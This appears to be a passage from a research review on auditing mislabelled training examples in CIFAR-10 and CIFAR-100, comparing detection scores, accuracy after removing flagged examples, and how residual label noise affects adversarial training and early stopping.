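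On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the audit had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 after the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. By then, the AUCs of the loss and two other gradient-based scores had fallen to between 0.73 and 0.76. When Li, Fan and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained the networks, natural accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points. On clean datasets, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the examples, so it discards few rare images by mistake.

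All of this concerns standard training, and no published study appears to have tested the audit with adversarial training. Hu and colleagues considered the general approach and expected it to require an extra training stage and to discard some correctly labelled examples, which could make the final network perform worse. The audit's high precision should reduce the loss of correctly labelled examples.

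Cleaning would also miss some errors. With one of the networks, the audit found 72% of the errors in the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, and 97% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. At these rates, removing the flagged examples would reduce the noise rate from 40% to about 16%. That may not prevent the late fall in robustness, because Chen and colleagues found that PGD-AT lost almost as much robustness late in training with 20% symmetric noise as with 40%. Early stopping would therefore still be necessary.

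The remaining errors might do less harm than random ones, because the audit misses most confusions between similar classes. On CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the human errors that crossed broad classes but only 28% of those within them. Late in adversarial training, swaps between similar classes did less damage than symmetric noise. Any cleaning is best done early. After two epochs of standard training, before the networks had fitted many wrong labels, counting the labels that differed from the networks' predictions estimated the noise rate about as well as the audit did.
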